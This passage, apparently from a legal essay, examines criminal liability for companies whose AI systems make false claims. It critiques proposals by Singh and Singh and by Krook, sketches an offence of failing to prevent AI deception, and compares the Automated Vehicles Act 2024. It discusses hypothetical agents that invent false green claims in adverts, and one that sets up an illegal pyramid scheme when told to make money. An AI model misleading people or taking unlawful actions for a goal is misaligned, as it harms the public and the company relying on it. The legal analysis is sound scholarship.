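Singh and Singh (2025) would go further and make companies strictly liable for false environmental claims made by AI, whatever anybody knew or intended. They would also require companies to monitor and audit AI systems that produce environmental reports. Their paper, *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing*, compares the law in India, the United States and the European Union, with some discussion of the UK.

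Two of their descriptions of existing law are wrong. They correctly explain that the identification doctrine treats a senior person's guilty mind as the company's, but later write that it makes company officers personally liable for corporate crimes. They also present the US Green Guides as a strict liability statute, but the Guides create no offence, so they are not a precedent for convicting a company without a guilty mind.

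Singh and Singh also rely on *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1994) as an example of liability without a guilty mind. The managers of a sewage plant in Hawaii had ordered staff to dump sludge into the ocean. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the managers knew their permit forbade this, but the managers did know about the dumping. In the no-warning version of the detergent case, by contrast, nobody at the company knew about the false advert.

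*United States v. Park* (1975), which they also cite, is more helpful to them. Rats had infested a supermarket chain's warehouse in Baltimore, and a jury convicted the chain's president, John Park, of a food safety offence. He had left the problem to his staff, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct it. That decision supports holding people to a high standard of care when they control a danger to the public, but not calling them fraudsters, since Park was not convicted of fraud.

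The same distinction is a problem for Singh and Singh's proposal. They acknowledge that criminal law has traditionally resisted strict liability for fraud, but do not really explain why it should stop doing so. If they only want an offence that covers false green claims without proof of intent, the UK already has one for claims to consumers. If they want strict liability for fraud itself, they need to answer the objection that the conviction would misdescribe what happened. Their suggestion of compulsory monitoring is more promising, because a company that ignored such a duty would have done something wrong.

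### Risks that everybody knows about

Krook's proposal is narrower and mainly concerns AI agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime. In one example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Krook would make users strictly liable when the risk was common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for risks to society as a whole.

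Krook's count of nine results out of twenty in which a party is not liable overstates the gap. The count covers four possible defendants in each of five scenarios, and one of the four is always the AI agent itself, which nobody can prosecute under present law. There is also no gap when one party is not liable but another is.

Language models are well known to invent claims, so Krook's rule could make the detergent company guilty in the no-warning version, even though nobody there had thought of the risk. But a court would have to decide how specific the common knowledge must be. Most people may know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing that tuning an agent on sales might spread one particular mistake through thousands of adverts.

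Krook also compares an AI agent to an escaped animal and suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971. Under that Act, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable for injuries it causes, even if it has never hurt anybody. The keeper of a dog is normally liable without proof of carelessness only if they knew about the characteristic that made the dog dangerous. Krook accepts that a rule based on the user's knowledge might not cover an AI agent with no history of dangerous behaviour. The detergent agent in the no-warning version is such an agent, because the company's tests had found no invented claims.

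To convict the company, Parliament would have to treat every AI advertising agent like a dangerous animal, which seems excessive for software whose product descriptions are usually accurate. The comparison is also weak because the Animals Act deals with compensation. People often accept that the keeper of a dangerous animal should pay for the damage it does without thinking that the keeper is a criminal.

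### A duty to prevent deception by AI

Parliament could instead create an offence of failing to prevent deception by an AI system. The company would have a reasonable-procedures defence, like the one for failing to prevent fraud, but the prosecutor would not have to prove that any person had committed a fraud. The offence might have three elements:

1. The company used an AI system to communicate with people outside it.
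2. The system made a false or misleading statement that was likely to affect somebody's decision.
3. The statement could have benefited the company.

The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had reasonable procedures when the system made the statement. For an advertising agent, these might include testing it before launch and after each major change, blocking environmental claims that do not match an approved record, and regularly checking a sample of adverts. Customers' complaints should also reach a person who can take an advert down. Written procedures would not be enough if nobody followed them, as with Mercer's checklists.

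The duty should not require a person to approve every sentence. Krook warns that reviewing each of an AI agent's decisions would slow the work drastically, and that reviewers may come to trust the system too much. Sampling would take far less work. If one advert in 100 contains the false energy claim, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Once the claim has spread to one advert in 20, a sample of 60 gives about the same chance. The reviewer would still have to compare the claim with the plant's figures, because "made with 100% renewable energy" does not look wrong by itself.

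In the no-warning version, the prosecutor could prove all three elements. The defence would probably fail for much the same reasons as a due diligence defence under the 2024 consumer Act. The company never retested the agent after tuning it, did no sampling and had no list of approved claims. A conviction would mean, correctly, that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop its software from misleading people.

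The result should be different for a company that blocked unapproved energy claims and checked its adverts every week. Suppose the false claim got through because the electricity supplier had sent the plant a convincing certificate with the wrong figure. The company would have a good defence, and it is hard to see what a conviction would achieve.

The new offence would add little for adverts aimed at consumers, since the existing offence, with its due diligence defence, already covers most of these cases. UK law has a similar offence for misleading adverts aimed at other businesses. The new offence would be more useful for statements to investors, such as those in the Law Commission's example, where a prosecutor must currently prove at least recklessness. Parliament could start with these statements if it wanted to fill a gap.

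However, the proposal has a fairness problem. An employee who gives an investor a wrong figure by honest mistake usually commits no crime, and neither does the company. Under the new offence, the company could be guilty if software made the same mistake. One justification for this difference is that an AI agent can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices, while the company can test it cheaply in advance. Parliament could also remove the difference by applying the duty to all large-scale automated communications, or to human sales teams as well.

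Some people would object to making the company prove its innocence. Employers already face a similar burden under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, where they may have to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more to protect people. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence. An employer chooses to run the business and should know what precautions it took. The same is true of a company that runs an AI agent. But the safety law protects people from injury and death, and a false claim about detergent is a weaker reason to shift the burden.

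### What Parliament did about self-driving cars

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed recommendations from the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart, deals with a similar problem in Great Britain. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the person in the driving seat may have done nothing wrong. The Act generally protects that person from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on, though they keep some other duties, such as responding when the car signals them to take over. The government will authorise a car only if a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how the car drives.

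The Act moves responsibility from the driver to the company without making the company guilty of the driver's offence. If the car does something that would be an offence if a person were in control, the Act calls it a "traffic infraction". The authorities can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the car's authorisation. The Act reserves criminal liability for more blameworthy conduct, such as giving the authorities false safety information or withholding important information.

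Parliament could treat AI advertising in much the same way. The CMA would deal with the false statement as a regulatory matter, and prosecutors would become involved if the company had hidden test results showing that its agent often invented claims. Copying the requirement for advance authorisation would make less sense, because a faulty car can kill somebody within seconds, whereas a company can withdraw a detergent advert and refund its customers.

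The detergent company might argue that it is like the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car, and that the firm that built the AI agent should be held responsible. That argument would be stronger if the company had used the agent as supplied. But its marketing department tuned the agent on sales and decided that nobody would review the adverts, so the company had much more control over the agent's behaviour than a motorist has over a self-driving car.
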